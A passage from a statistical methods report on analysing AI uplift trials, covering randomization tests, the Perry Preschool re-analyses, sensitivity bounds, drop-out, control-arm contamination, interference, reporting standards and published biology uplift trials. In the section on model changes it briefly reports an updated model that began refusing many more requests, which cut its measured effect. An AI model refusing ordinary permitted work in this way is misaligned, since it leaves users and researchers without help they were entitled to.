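2. They ranked the other children by IQ and separated the odd ranks from the even ranks.
3. They exchanged some children between the two groups to balance sex and family background while keeping IQ roughly equal.
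4. They flipped a coin to decide which group got the program.
5. They moved some children of single working mothers, who weren't available for the home visits, from the program to the control group.

Nobody recorded how much balance was enough in step 3 or which children moved in step 5. Step 5 is more troubling, because a mother's work and free time could affect how her child did later. The original draw no longer exists, so an analyst can't return those children to their original groups.

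Heckman and colleagues treated the mother's availability as an unknown yes-or-no fact about each family. If a child ended up in the program or had a mother who didn't work, the mother must have been available. That left 18 families where her availability was unknown, and so 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible patterns of availability.

Under any one pattern, other allocations were just as likely as the real one. Two families with the same recorded characteristics and the same availability could have traded places. The coin could also have landed the other way, switching the arms for everyone in a cohort except the children with unavailable mothers, who would have ended up in the control group regardless. Heckman and colleagues ran a randomization test with these allocations for every pattern and kept the largest p-value. Since one of the patterns is true, this worst-case test has at most the intended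 false positive rate.

The team tested 29 outcomes separately for the 72 boys and 51 girls and corrected for multiple testing within groups of related outcomes. They used a significance threshold of 0.10 because the sample was small. Shuffling everyone freely, which ignores how the staff formed the arms, gives 8 significant results for boys and 22 for girls. The worst-case test also gives 8 for boys but only 6 for girls.

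For girls, the six results that survived were IQ at age 4, high school graduation, grades, criminal charges, and two measures of employment at 19. Of the girls in the program, 84% finished high school, compared with 23% of the other girls. For boys, the results that survived were IQ at age 4, all five school achievement tests at 14, charges for crimes with victims, and months without a job at around 27.

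Karapakula and Heckman modeled the same steps differently. In their model, the staff accepted any split whose imbalance was below some unknown limit, and each acceptable split was equally likely. The staff could arrange special home visits for only a few working mothers, and chose those mothers impartially.

The final group sizes limit which unrecorded transfers could have happened. One cohort had 22 children without older siblings in the study, so the staff must have started with two groups of 11. The final groups had 12 children in the control arm and 10 in the program, so one of the three control children with working mothers must have been moved there from the program. Another cohort had 21 such children and ended with groups of 12 and 9, so one or two of five possible children must have moved, which leaves 15 possible starting assignments. The staff accepted the real starting assignment,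 so their limit on imbalance was at least as high as the lowest imbalance among the possible ones.

The worst-case p-value is then

p = the largest value of Pᵣ(T ≥ T(actual)) over every rule r that fits the records

where Pᵣ is the probability under rule r. There are too many such rules to try them all. Karapakula and Heckman sampled 900 for each of 20 combinations of the other unknowns, and also calculated a higher p-value to allow for the rules they had missed.

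The two models disagree most about the boys' achievement tests. These are the p-values before correction for multiple testing:

| Boys' test at age 14 | Free shuffling | Worst case, unavailable mothers | Worst case, limited visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.076 | 0.036 | 0.171 |
| Arithmetic | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0.119 |
| Language | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Language mechanics | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
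| Spelling | 0.090 | 0.012 | 0.123 |

After correction, Karapakula and Heckman found significant effects for boys only on IQ at ages 4 and 5. For girls, only the effects on IQ at age 4 and high school graduation remained significant under their strictest version. They concluded that the choice of model for the reassignments "vitally affects inference".

Both models have weak points. Karapakula and Heckman object to the other model because a mother's availability depended partly on how many special visits the staff could manage, and because the exchanges in step 3 didn't always involve children with neighboring IQ ranks. But their own model assumes that the staff didn't favor some working mothers over others, which nobody can check. The other model allows availability to be related to how the children would have turned out. The graduation result for girls holds under both models, so it is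 much more convincing than the boys' test scores. *The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife*, a later follow-up by Heckman and Karapakula, again used conservative tests and still found long-term effects on crime, employment and health, especially for males.

### How unequal the odds would have to be

Sometimes a team can't even list the plausible assignment rules, as when a coordinator assigned people by hand and said it was random. Paul Rosenbaum developed a sensitivity analysis for this kind of doubt, mainly for studies without randomization. It measures how unequal people's chances of getting the treatment would have to be to overturn the result.

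The method is simplest when researchers pair similar people and give the model to one person in each pair. If the two people's probabilities of getting it are π₁ and π₂, the analyst assumes that

1/Γ ≤ π₁(1 − π₂) / (π₂(1 − π₁)) ≤ Γ

In a fair draw, both people in a pair have the same odds of getting the model, so Γ = 1. With Γ = 2, one person's odds may be up to twice the other's. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) explains that the favored person then gets the model with a probability of at most Γ/(1 + Γ), or two-thirds. *Re-Evaluating Strengthened-IV Designs* (2019) reports Rosenbaum's result that, for a large class of statistics, the p-value is largest if the hidden bias always favored the person with the higher score.

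Suppose an uplift trial has ten pairs in which the two people got different scores, and the person with the model did better in nine of them. (Pairs with equal scores don't affect this test.) The worst-case p-value is the chance of at least nine successes in ten tries, each with a probability of Γ/(1 + Γ):

| Γ | Largest chance that the higher scorer got the model | Worst-case one-sided p-value |
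|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.046 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.104 |

The p-value crosses 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.54. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this changepoint the sensitivity value. In the example, a coordinator who gave the model to the more promising person 61% of the time could have produced the result even if the model had no effect. That much bias is easy to believe if the coordinator knew the participants and chose by hand, but much harder to believe if a computer program made the assignments and saved a log.

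For comparison, *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) used the method to test whether repeating a grade made students in Chile less likely to repeat another one later. The conclusion held as long as matched students' odds of repeating the first grade differed by no more than 34%.

A single Γ can be too pessimistic because it allows the same large bias in every pair. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) raises this objection for studies in which only a few matched groups may be badly biased. An uplift trial with one or two suspected swaps fits this description. If someone rigged two of the ten pairs so that the higher scorer was certain to get the model, a fair draw would need at least seven successes in the other eight to match the observed result, and the probability of that is 0.035. With three rigged pairs, the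 probability is 0.063. The result therefore stays significant at the 0.05 level under any tampering with two pairs, but not under any tampering with three.

Most uplift trials don't pair people. In those trials, the analyst can label each person favored or unfavored and multiply an allocation's probability by Γ for each favored person it puts in the model arm. The analyst then tries different favored groups to find the largest p-value. In the unstratified 12-person example, the one-sided p-value was 0.032. It rises to 0.05 at a Γ of only about 1.3 when the favored people are the seven who scored at least 2, so even a slightly biased draw could make the result non-significant.

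### Why analyzing only the finishers goes wrong

When people drop out, analyzing only those who finished can invalidate the randomization test, even if the original draw was perfect. The sharp null hypothesis implies that each person would have scored the same in either arm, but it doesn't specify who would have finished in the other arm.

Suppose a trial has 110 participants, half in each arm, and the model has no effect on scores. Half the participants would score 3 in either arm, and the other half would score 1. Working without the model is frustrating, so half of the control participants who would score 1 drop out. The remaining control participants average about 2.33, compared with 2 in the model arm, so the model appears to lower scores. A randomization test that shuffles the finishers' arm labels would reject the null hypothesis at 0.05 roughly 40% of the time, and more often in a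 larger trial.

A randomization test on the participants who remain is valid if the same people would have dropped out whichever arm they were in. The trial is then in effect a smaller trial of the people who would always stay. Equal drop-out rates don't guarantee that the same people would have left either arm, because weaker participants may leave one arm and stronger participants the other.

The staff of the Perry study originally assigned 128 children, but four moved away and one died soon after the study began. Karapakula and Heckman assumed that these losses had nothing to do with the program and left the five children out of the comparison. They still included the five children when redrawing the assignment, because the staff had assigned them along with everyone else. Karapakula and Heckman didn't know one child's sex or whether another child's mother worked, so they ran the analysis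 for all four combinations.

### Ways to score the people who left

In the 12-person example, suppose that two people quit: the one who would have scored 0 without the model, and the one who would have scored 1 with it. The finishers scored 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 without the model and 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 with it. The analyst can treat the two missing scores in several ways:

| Score for the person who left the model arm | Score for the person who left the control arm | Difference in means | Two-sided p-value |
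|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 1.40 | 0.048 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.158 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.83 | 0.013 |

With all 12 real scores, the p-value was 0.065. Losing two people and ignoring them made the evidence look stronger.

Giving both people 0, the lowest score, produces an exact test of a slightly different null hypothesis, that the model changed neither anyone's score nor whether they finished. The test is exact because, under that hypothesis, everyone's recorded result is the same in either arm. This approach makes sense if quitting is a real failure. Someone who gives up on the vitamin C protocol has no protocol, and researchers running a misuse trial may only care about people who produce something usable. But if people quit because their work schedules changed, 0 is a poor measure of their ability. And if the model makes the task more pleasant, a significant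 result may only mean that people stayed longer.

Worst-case imputation fills in the missing scores in the way least favorable to the trial's finding, as in the third row of the table. If the p-value is still significant, it would be significant whatever the missing people would have scored. But the method greatly reduces power, and in this example two missing people are enough to make the result non-significant.

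The last two rows also give bounds on the difference in means, from 0.50 to 1.83. On a scale from 0 to K, with shares d₁ and d₀ missing in the two arms, the width of the bounds is

K(d₁ + d₀)

On a rubric from 0 to 4, losing 10% of each arm makes the worst-case bounds on the difference in mean scores 0.8 points wide, which is larger than many plausible effects. The bounds on the difference in the share of people who reach a threshold are 20 percentage points wide. Neither range includes the uncertainty from random assignment.

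Narrower bounds require an assumption. One that could suit many uplift trials, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, is that the treatment may keep some people from quitting but never makes anyone quit. Suppose 50 of 55 people finish in the model arm and 40 of 55 in the control arm. Under this assumption, about ten of the 50 would have quit without the model. Removing the ten highest scores from the model arm gives a lower bound on the effect among people who would finish in either arm, and removing the ten lowest gives an upper bound. The assumption fails if the model makes some people quit, for example by refusing to answer them.

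Another option is reweighting, which gives more weight to finishers who resemble the people who left. Practitioners mentioned it in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues. It works if leavers and finishers in the same arm with the same baseline characteristics would have scored about the same. Karapakula and Heckman combined reweighting with regression. For the Perry boys' reading test, this reduced a raw difference of 4.9 points to 1.8, partly because it also adjusted for baseline differences between the arms.

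For most uplift trials, scoring drop-outs as 0 is a reasonable main analysis if the team decided before the trial that quitting counts as failure. The report should also give the worst-case p-value and the number of drop-outs in each arm. Preventing drop-out is better than any of these methods. However, according to Paskov and colleagues, some researchers choose more selective samples to keep people in the study, which makes their participants less representative.

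### Secret AI use in the control arm

Contamination, the use of AI by people assigned to work without it, is harder to prevent in uplift trials than in medicine. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug themselves, whereas anyone with an internet connection can probably find a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues class contamination as a familiar problem for which the standard remedies are inadequate.

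A randomization test that compares people by assigned arm remains valid despite contamination. The sharp null is then that assignment to the model arm changed nobody's score. If that is true, someone who secretly used a chatbot in the control arm would have got the same score in the model arm. All scores therefore stay fixed when the assignments are redrawn, so the false positive rate is correct.

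The test does lose power. If a share c of the control arm uses AI as effectively as the model arm does, the average difference shrinks to 1 − c times its original size. The number of participants needed to detect it rises by a factor of about

1 / (1 − c)²

The trial needs 1.6 times as many people with 20% contamination and 2.8 times as many with 40%. Contamination is especially dangerous in a misuse trial, because a non-significant result may look reassuring when the control arm had much the same help.

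When some participants don't follow their assignment, the difference in mean scores measures the effect of being offered the model, compared with whatever the control arm actually used. To estimate the effect of use, analysts can divide that difference by the gap in AI use between the arms. For instance, if 95% of the model arm and 25% of the control arm used AI and the mean scores differ by 0.4 points, the estimated effect of use is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57 points. This estimate applies to people whose use depended on their arm, and it assumes that assignment affected scores only through use. Dividing by the gap doesn't strengthen the evidence against the sharp null.

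Practitioners suggested monitoring the control arm and removing people who break the rules, or offering an "amnesty" after the study so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. Finding out who used AI is useful, but excluding them creates the same problem as drop-out. If the model has no effect on scores and half of the weaker people in the control arm use a chatbot, removing them produces the same false difference of 0.33 points as in the earlier example. Researchers should keep everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis and report how many people admitted to using AI.

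Prevention avoids this trade-off. Practitioners also proposed restricted laptops, blocked websites and better incentives. Paying people for high scores makes them try harder, but it gives control participants a reason to cheat.

### When the model changes partway through

Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and class only one as specific to language models: the model can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee described a model that began refusing many more requests after an update, by which time the team could no longer use the earlier version. The interviewers found that researchers were often unsure which version they were studying.

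The randomization test remains valid when the model is updated during the trial, because if no version changed anyone's score, the scores would be the same under every allocation. A rejection shows that at least one version changed someone's score, but not which one.

Like contamination, a change of model version during a trial can alter the size and meaning of the effect. If the first version raises scores by 0.6 points and the second, used for the other half of the trial, has no effect because it refuses to help, the average effect is 0.3 points. Detecting that takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.6 points. The average is also of limited use to a developer that plans to release only one of the versions.

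Paskov and colleagues distinguish an update that reaches everyone at once from one that leaves participants using different versions at the same time. They consider the second a threat to internal validity because the treatment is no longer the same for everyone. That is a fair objection to an estimate of "the effect of the model", but the sharp null can still be tested.

If the researchers know when the model was updated and assigned people to both arms before and after that date, they can run a separate test for each period. Comparing the two periods is riskier, because the researchers didn't randomize who took part in each one. Using a fixed copy of the model, and recording its version number in the logs, avoids mid-trial updates, though the team usually needs the developer's cooperation to get one. Short laboratory tasks are less likely to be affected than studies that last for months.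 The control arm can change too, for instance if a search engine starts showing AI-written answers.

### Participants who affect each other

Giving each participant just two potential scores assumes that nobody's score depends on which arm other people are in. Statisticians call such dependence interference. Paskov and colleagues expect it particularly in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people share what they learn.

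Suppose Ana has the model and tells Ben, who doesn't, how to calibrate his measurement. Ben's score then depends on Ana's assignment as well as his own. With four people and two places in the model arm, Ben could have up to six different scores, one for each allocation, instead of two.

A randomization test is still exact for the hypothesis that nobody's score depends on the allocation, whether through their own access or someone else's. Li, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Randomization Inference for Peer Effects*, point out that this test requires a known assignment mechanism but none of the assumptions about peer effects that their other methods need. Rejecting the hypothesis means concluding that someone's access affected someone's score.

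But the test can't establish that people benefit from their own access. Sharing tips usually makes the arms more alike, which hides a real benefit. Interference can also create a difference where there is no benefit. If the researchers offer a prize for the best protocol, people without the model may decide they can't win and stop trying. The model arm would then score higher even if the model helped none of its users.

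The null hypothesis that a participant's own access makes no difference, but other people's might, is not sharp. It doesn't determine what Ben would have scored if Ana had been in the control arm, so the analyst can't fill in the scores for a redraw that moves her. One solution is to redraw fewer people. Suppose 30 participants come in ten groups of three friends, and people share tips only within their group. The analyst picks one person from each group without looking at the arms or scores, leaves the other 20 where they were, and shuffles only the ten labels. This assumes that the trial assigned access by drawing a fixed number of names from the whole list. Each of the ten has the same friends in the same arms in every redraw, so the test is valid for the effect of their own access. However, it uses only a third of the scores and has much less power.

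Designing the trial to prevent interference is often more practical. The Perry staff put siblings in the same arm for this reason. *A cluster randomised trial of a telephone-based intervention for parents*, a study of young children's fruit and vegetable consumption, assigned whole preschools to each arm so that parents wouldn't pass the advice on to parents in the other arm at the same preschool. An uplift team can do the same with offices, classes or groups of friends. The randomization test must then reassign whole groups, and the effect it detects includes any help group members gave each other. That effect may be more relevant if people would normally use the model alongside colleagues, but not if the concern is a person working alone.

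## Reading the two analyses together and reporting them

After running ANCOVA and the randomization test, a team has two p-values for the same comparison. The size of the gap between them matters more than whether they both fall on the same side of a threshold. An ANCOVA p-value of 0.049 and a randomization p-value of 0.052 agree closely, although only one is significant at 0.05. Values of 0.001 and 0.04 are both significant, but the difference needs explaining.

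### The four possible results

| Result | What it supports | Likely causes of a misleading result, in the order to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | The model probably changed scores, and ANCOVA's assumptions about their distribution are not the reason for the result | Wrong assignment rule in both analyses; unequal variances with unequal arms; one influential participant |
| Only ANCOVA rejects | The evidence depends on ANCOVA's assumptions | Ties; influential participants; unequal variances; different covariates; wrong assignment rule |
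| Only the randomization test rejects | Either the redraws are wrong or ANCOVA is too cautious | Wrong assignment rule; different covariates; unequal variances; influential participants |
| Neither rejects | The trial did not detect an effect, which may still exist | Ties and floor effects; weak covariates; influential participants; wrong assignment rule |

When only ANCOVA rejects, the analyst can check for ties first, because they raise the randomization p-value and take only a minute to assess. If the mid-p value is close to ANCOVA's p-value, ties explain most of the gap. The analyst can then rerun both analyses leaving out one participant at a time, and compare the plain difference with the studentized one. Finally, the analyst can confirm that both analyses adjust for the same baselines and that the redraws match the assignment log. In the acid reflux trial, three outcomes were significant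 at 0.05 only with ANCOVA, and Ottoboni and colleagues suspected skewed scores and unequal error variances.

Ties can't explain the opposite result, unless rounding errors make the program miss some of them. A programming mistake, such as shuffling individuals when the trial assigned whole sessions, is more likely. The regression may also have ignored part of the design. *Minimization in randomized clinical trials* (Coart, 2023) notes that conventional tests keep their false positive rate after minimization but can be conservative if they aren't stratified. If that is the cause, adding the minimization factors to the ANCOVA should remove the difference between the two analyses.

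The team should decide before the trial what it will conclude in each case. A sensible default is to keep the ANCOVA estimate as the main result, report any disagreement beside it, and call the evidence method-dependent if the checks don't explain the gap.

### Young's re-analysis of economics experiments

The largest comparison of the two approaches comes from economics. *Channelling Fisher* (Young, 2018; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2019) reran 1,780 regressions from 53 papers, of which 14 reported laboratory experiments and 39 reported field experiments.

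In the average paper, 21.6% of the reported treatment effects were significant at 0.01 by the paper's own methods, and 35.4% at 0.05. With randomization tests, 22% fewer effects were significant at 0.01 and 13% fewer at 0.05. When Young tested all the effects in a table together, the reductions were 49% and 33% compared with conventional joint tests.

Most of the individual results that lost significance moved only into the next band of p-values, for example from below 0.01 to between 0.01 and 0.05. In the joint tests, the most common move was to a p-value above 0.20.

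Young traced the losses to leverage, a measure of how much a single observation can affect a regression estimate. If ten of 20 people have the model and the regression has no covariates, everyone has the same leverage. If only two of the 20 have it, each of those two has 45% of the total leverage, so the standard error depends mainly on their two scores. It then varies much more from trial to trial than the usual t distribution allows for.

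In the third of papers with the most concentrated leverage, randomization tests found 35% fewer significant effects at the 0.01 level and 26% fewer at 0.05. The two methods hardly differed in the third with the least concentrated leverage. The first table of main results also held up well, with a loss of about 3% at the 0.05 level. The losses grew as authors split their samples into subgroups and added interactions.

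*Hyping Fisher* (Simonsohn, 2021) attributed the randomization test's advantage largely to a default in the statistics program Stata, which computes robust standard errors using HC1, a method that performs poorly in small samples. Most of the advantage disappeared when Simonsohn used HC3 to rerun the simulations in which HC1 had produced too many false positives. Simonsohn also objected that randomization tests are easy to program wrongly and give no confidence intervals, and concluded that they aren't worth the trouble for most papers.

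This is a stronger objection to Young's remedy than to the finding that published p-values were too small. Young also used the jackknife, which is equivalent to HC3 in a linear regression, and on the published data it removed about as many significant results as randomization did. But HC3 can still produce too many false positives when one arm is small. In Young's simulation with two treated people out of 20 and the same effect for everyone, the false positive rate was 24.1% with HC1, 14.0% with the jackknife and 4.6% with a randomization test of the t-statistic. With ten people in each arm, all three rates were between 4.4% and 4.8%.

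The two also disagreed about outliers. Young found that removing one observation could eliminate significance at the 0.01 level in 35% of the results that had it. Simonsohn simulated normally distributed data without outliers, with 50 people per group and no true effect, and got 41%. So losing significance when one participant is dropped isn't, by itself, evidence of a problem. A team that runs this check needs a similar simulation for comparison.

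*What does Alwyn Young's paper mean for analysis of experiments?*, published by Development Impact, is the economist David McKenzie's response to an earlier draft of Young's paper. McKenzie argued that a joint test of every effect often doesn't address what researchers want to know. For example, a researcher may expect a $50,000 grant to raise a firm's profits but not expect the same of ten kinds of motivational text message. McKenzie also thought ordinary standard errors were usually right when researchers randomized individuals and controlled for strata, but still recommended wider use of randomization tests and pre-analysis plans.

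Later evidence supports the concern about HC1. Kranz (2024), in *From Replications to Revelations*, found that 98.1% of 40,571 regressions with robust standard errors used HC1. In a subset of regressions with at most 1,000 observations, fewer than 10% of the results with HC1 p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 stayed significant with HC3. In Kranz's simulations based on 608 published regressions, HC1 and HC2 rejected the null too often with the usual degrees of freedom, and HC3 was the most conservative. The best methods adjusted the degrees of freedom for how concentrated the leverage was.

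This suggests that in an uplift trial with two equal arms and one or two baselines, the two methods will usually give similar p-values for the main comparison, apart from the effect of ties. Larger gaps are likely in subgroup comparisons, such as six experts with the model against two without it. A team should therefore run the randomization test on those comparisons too, and use either HC2 with adjusted degrees of freedom or HC3 in the regression.

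### Sensitivity or supplementary analysis

Clinical trial plans have to classify every extra analysis. The 2019 E9(R1) guideline for drug trials, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), distinguishes two kinds. A sensitivity analysis tests whether the main estimate depends on the assumptions behind it, and must be "focused on the same estimand". A supplementary analysis helps readers understand the data more fully, and generally carries less weight.

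According to *Estimation of treatment effects in short‐term depression studies*, an analysis whose estimand differs from the original's in even one attribute can't be a sensitivity analysis for it. A randomization test therefore doesn't seem to qualify, even though its purpose is to check ANCOVA's assumptions. The estimand in an uplift trial is usually an average effect, whereas the sharp null concerns individual scores, and the test doesn't produce a new estimate to compare with ANCOVA's.

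Calling the test supplementary doesn't fully define its role. *Principles and recommendations for incorporating estimands into clinical study protocol templates* reports no consensus on whether a supplementary analysis should target the same estimand or a different one. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (December 2025) asked ICH to clarify the term. They had found it used in three ways: for a different method with the same estimand, for an analysis with a slightly different estimand, and for extra information that helps readers interpret an estimate.

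The choice of statistic can help decide whether a randomization test is a sensitivity analysis or a supplementary one. If the test uses the robust t-value from the planned regression, it is also an approximate test of the weak null. It can then reasonably count as a sensitivity analysis of the ANCOVA p-value, with a note that it matches the estimand only in large samples. The exact test of the sharp null is supplementary, as is a test based on ranks. ICH also warns that changing several parts of an analysis at once makes it hard to tell which change altered the result, which is another reason to keep the covariates and statistic the same.

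### When neither analysis finds uplift

Both analyses can miss the same effect for the same reason, so two non-significant p-values from the same trial are not independent evidence of safety.

Null results affect decisions. A researcher writing for METR about the 153-novice biology trial reports that several people lowered their estimates of risk somewhat after it found no significant effect on completing all the core tasks. The result was informative partly because experts and forecasters had registered their predictions beforehand. But the trial had limited power, and its participants may not have got the most out of the models. 40% never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so the result described older models by the time it appeared.

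A report of a null result should therefore say how large an effect the data leave open. This requires an interval or a margin.

### Intervals from a randomization test

A confidence interval can be built from any test by finding all the effects that the test doesn't reject, a method called test inversion. For a randomization test, the analyst usually assumes that the model adds the same number of points, τ, to everyone's score. This fixes what each person would score under a redrawn allocation:

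new score = actual score − τ × (1 if the person had the model) + τ × (1 if the redraw gives them the model)

The analyst tests one value of τ after another, and the 95% interval contains every value with a p-value above 0.05. This partly answers Simonsohn's objection about confidence intervals, at least for outcomes such as time or money.

On a rubric from 0 to 4, a constant shift rarely makes sense, because someone who would score 4 without the model can't gain a point and the rubric has no half points. In the invented trial of 100 people, both arms included scores of 0 and 4. If the model had added a point to everyone's score, a person who scored 0 with it would have scored −1 without it. If it had taken a point away, a person who scored 4 with it would have scored 5 without it. The only constant shift those scores allow is zero. A program would still print an interval, but any value in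 it other than zero would imply impossible scores.

An alternative is to invert the studentized test and interpret the resulting interval as an approximate range for the average effect, which doesn't require everyone to gain equally. With equal arms of reasonable size, this interval will usually be close to the regression interval, which is simpler to report.

An exact alternative bounds the attributable effect, which is the number of successes that the model caused. Suppose five of 50 people in each arm write a usable protocol. If the model had caused all five successes in its arm, that arm would have had none without it, compared with five in the control arm. Random assignment would put all five in the control arm only 2.8% of the time. If the model had caused four, the arms would have had one and five successes without it, and random assignment would produce a split at least that uneven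 in the same direction 10.2% of the time. With 95% confidence, the model therefore caused at most four more successes than it prevented among the 50 people who used it. This method works without assuming that the model affects everyone equally, but its result applies only to those 50 people.

### Ruling out uplift with a margin

To claim that a model gives no important uplift, a team has to say beforehand how much uplift would be important. It sets a margin, such as a 15-percentage-point increase in the share of people who produce a usable protocol. It then reverses the usual null hypothesis, so that the null is uplift at least as large as the margin. The team rejects this null if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval falls below the margin.

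In the example with five successes in each arm, the estimated uplift is zero and the upper limit is about 10 percentage points, so the trial rules out uplift of 15 points but not of 5. With ten people per arm and one success in each, the estimate is again zero, but the upper limit is well over 20 points. An ordinary test gives p = 1 in both trials, so the p-value alone does not show this difference.

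The margin largely determines the size of the trial. If 10% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 50 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out uplift of 15 percentage points. Ruling out 5 points takes about 445 per arm, far more than most uplift trials recruit. METR mentions 15 points as an example of larger uplift that would inform policy, but doesn't propose it as a safe limit. A misuse trial might need a smaller margin if even a few additional people gaining the capability would be a serious problem.

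Mistakes that make the arms more alike are especially dangerous here. ICH warns that in trials meant to show that treatments are similar, patients who stop their treatment or take another medicine can make the groups look alike even when the treatments differ. In an uplift trial, contamination and scoring every drop-out as 0 can have the same effect. The team should measure AI use in the control arm and show how the upper limit changes under less favorable assumptions about drop-outs.

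### Simulating power before the trial

Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Simulation can estimate it for both analyses at once:

```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw a pre-test score for each person
    draw their scores with and without the model
    arms = assign(people, trial_rule)
    keep only the score for each person's arm
    run ANCOVA
    run the randomization test with 999 redraws
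    record whether each p-value is at most 0.05
```

A test's estimated power is the share of runs in which it rejects the null hypothesis. With 2,000 runs, the standard error is at most 1.1 percentage points. A second simulation in which both scores are always the same gives the false positive rate.

The simulated scores should look like real rubric scores. Ottoboni and colleagues generated continuous scores and removed the fractional part, which produces whole numbers but doesn't cluster people at the lowest score. For a rubric, it is better to use pilot data to set the share of people at each level, then draw scores from those shares. The analyst must also decide how strongly the pre-test predicts the final score and which levels the model changes.

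A simple case with a known answer is useful for checking the code. Suppose 20% of people reach level 3 without the model and 50% reach it with the model, and the outcome is simply whether they reached it. Without a pre-test, ANCOVA is the same as a t-test, and the randomization test is the same as Fisher's exact test. Adding up the probabilities of all possible results gives these rejection rates for two-sided tests at 0.05:

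| | 10 per arm | 40 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Power, t-test | 25% | 82% |
| Power, randomization test | 13% | 75% |
| False positives, t-test | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| False positives, randomization test | 0.8% | 2.8% |

(For false positives, 20% of people reach level 3 in either arm.)

With ten people per arm, neither test is likely to detect even this large effect, and the randomization test fails to confirm almost half of the t-test's significant results even though nothing is wrong with the trial. With 40 per arm, it fails to confirm about 8% of them. Researchers running very small trials should therefore expect the two tests to disagree and shouldn't treat each disagreement as a sign that ANCOVA failed.

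The t-test's false positive rate of 3.0% is an average across trials with different numbers of successes. Many of these trials have too few successes for any result to be significant, which lowers the average. For some numbers of successes, the rate is higher than 3.0%.

Some of the gap in power comes from the randomization test's lower false positive rate. Young found that the two methods had almost identical power when both had the intended false positive rate. Young also suggests judging a test by its power divided by its false positive rate, and this ratio is higher for the randomization test at both sample sizes here. The ratio is a poor guide to choosing a test, though, because lowering the significance threshold usually raises it for any test. Using the full rubric or adjusting for a pre-test would produce fewer ties and should narrow the gap in power.

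A team that requires both tests to reject before claiming uplift should plan its sample size around the probability that both reject. In this example, that probability equals the randomization test's power.

### What to register and report

Medical journals already have a standard for reporting randomized trials, the 30-item checklist in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Under its new open science section, authors give the trial's registration number and say where readers can find the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, the anonymized data and the code. They also state whether the trial aimed to show a difference or to rule one out, who was in each analysis, and how they handled missing data.

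Unplanned changes need particular care. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports changed, added or left out at least one primary outcome and none of those reports mentioned the changes. ICH recommends labeling each analysis as planned, added while the trial was still blinded, or added afterwards. For a randomization test, readers can then tell whether the team chose the statistic or the number of redraws after seeing the ANCOVA result.

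An uplift team can register the following details before the trial and report them again with the results:

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Assignment | The code, software version, random seed and log of who went where. Keep the seed private until assignment is complete |
| Strata and groups | Every stratum, block, session or team that the assignment used, and any minimization factors |
| Estimand and margin | The outcome, the participants it covers, the treatment of drop-outs, and the margin if the aim is to rule out uplift |
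| Statistic | The exact formula, including covariates and the type of standard error |
| Redraws | The number of draws and their seed, or a statement that the analyst went through every allocation |
| Sidedness | One-sided or two-sided, the threshold, and how the analyst counts the opposite tail if the arms are unequal |
| Results | The estimate and its interval, both p-values, the nearest attainable p-values, and the number of people at each score in each arm |
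| Deviations | Each change, with its date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by arm |

In a misuse trial, the team can usually publish the scores, arm labels and baselines while withholding the sensitive tasks and answers. Outsiders can then repeat both analyses.

For a trial with 40 people per arm, the main result might read:

> The model arm scored 0.42 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.80; ANCOVA with HC2 standard errors, two-sided p = 0.030). A randomization test of the same t-statistic, with 20,000 redraws of the treatment assignment within two experience strata, gave a two-sided p-value of 0.037. Both analyses followed the registered plan.

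## Published uplift trials examined with this check

To run a randomization test on a published trial, an analyst has to know how the researchers decided who got the model. Four uplift trials from 2026 differ widely in how much they disclose about this. Active Site, the research organization that ran the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, released the program that assigned its participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio randomized some people and alternated others between conditions. Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release Amazon model on the largest sample of the four, but they don't explain how they formed their groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the size of each group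 but not how people were assigned to it.

| Trial | People | Assignment | Scores | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 | Random within two daily sessions | Tasks completed; furthest step reached | Fisher's exact test; ordinal regression |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Alternation for 10 people, random for 47 | Mostly accuracy | Odds ratio with a 95% interval |
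| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Unstated, with balancing on AI experience | 11-point scales and percentages | Wilcoxon tests with Bonferroni |
| Anthropic | 28 | Unstated | 96-point rubric; 18 possible critical failures | Unnamed |

### A trial with a public assignment program

Participants in the Active Site trial chose a morning or an afternoon session, and an independent statistician randomized them within each session. The randomization program took its seed from a public stream of random numbers run by NIST, the US standards agency, at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody could try several seeds and keep the most convenient draw. The draw put 77 people in the model arm and 76 in the internet-only arm.

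The team calls its method "stratified simple randomization", which could mean either that the program fixed the size of each arm within a session or that it flipped a coin for each person. Coin flips would split 153 people as evenly as 76 and 77 only 13% of the time, so fixed sizes seem more likely, and the published code should show which method was used. In both cases, the analyst can use the same randomization test, which shuffles the labels within each session and keeps the arm sizes the same. If the program flipped fair coins, the test is still valid as long as the analyst decides on it in advance.

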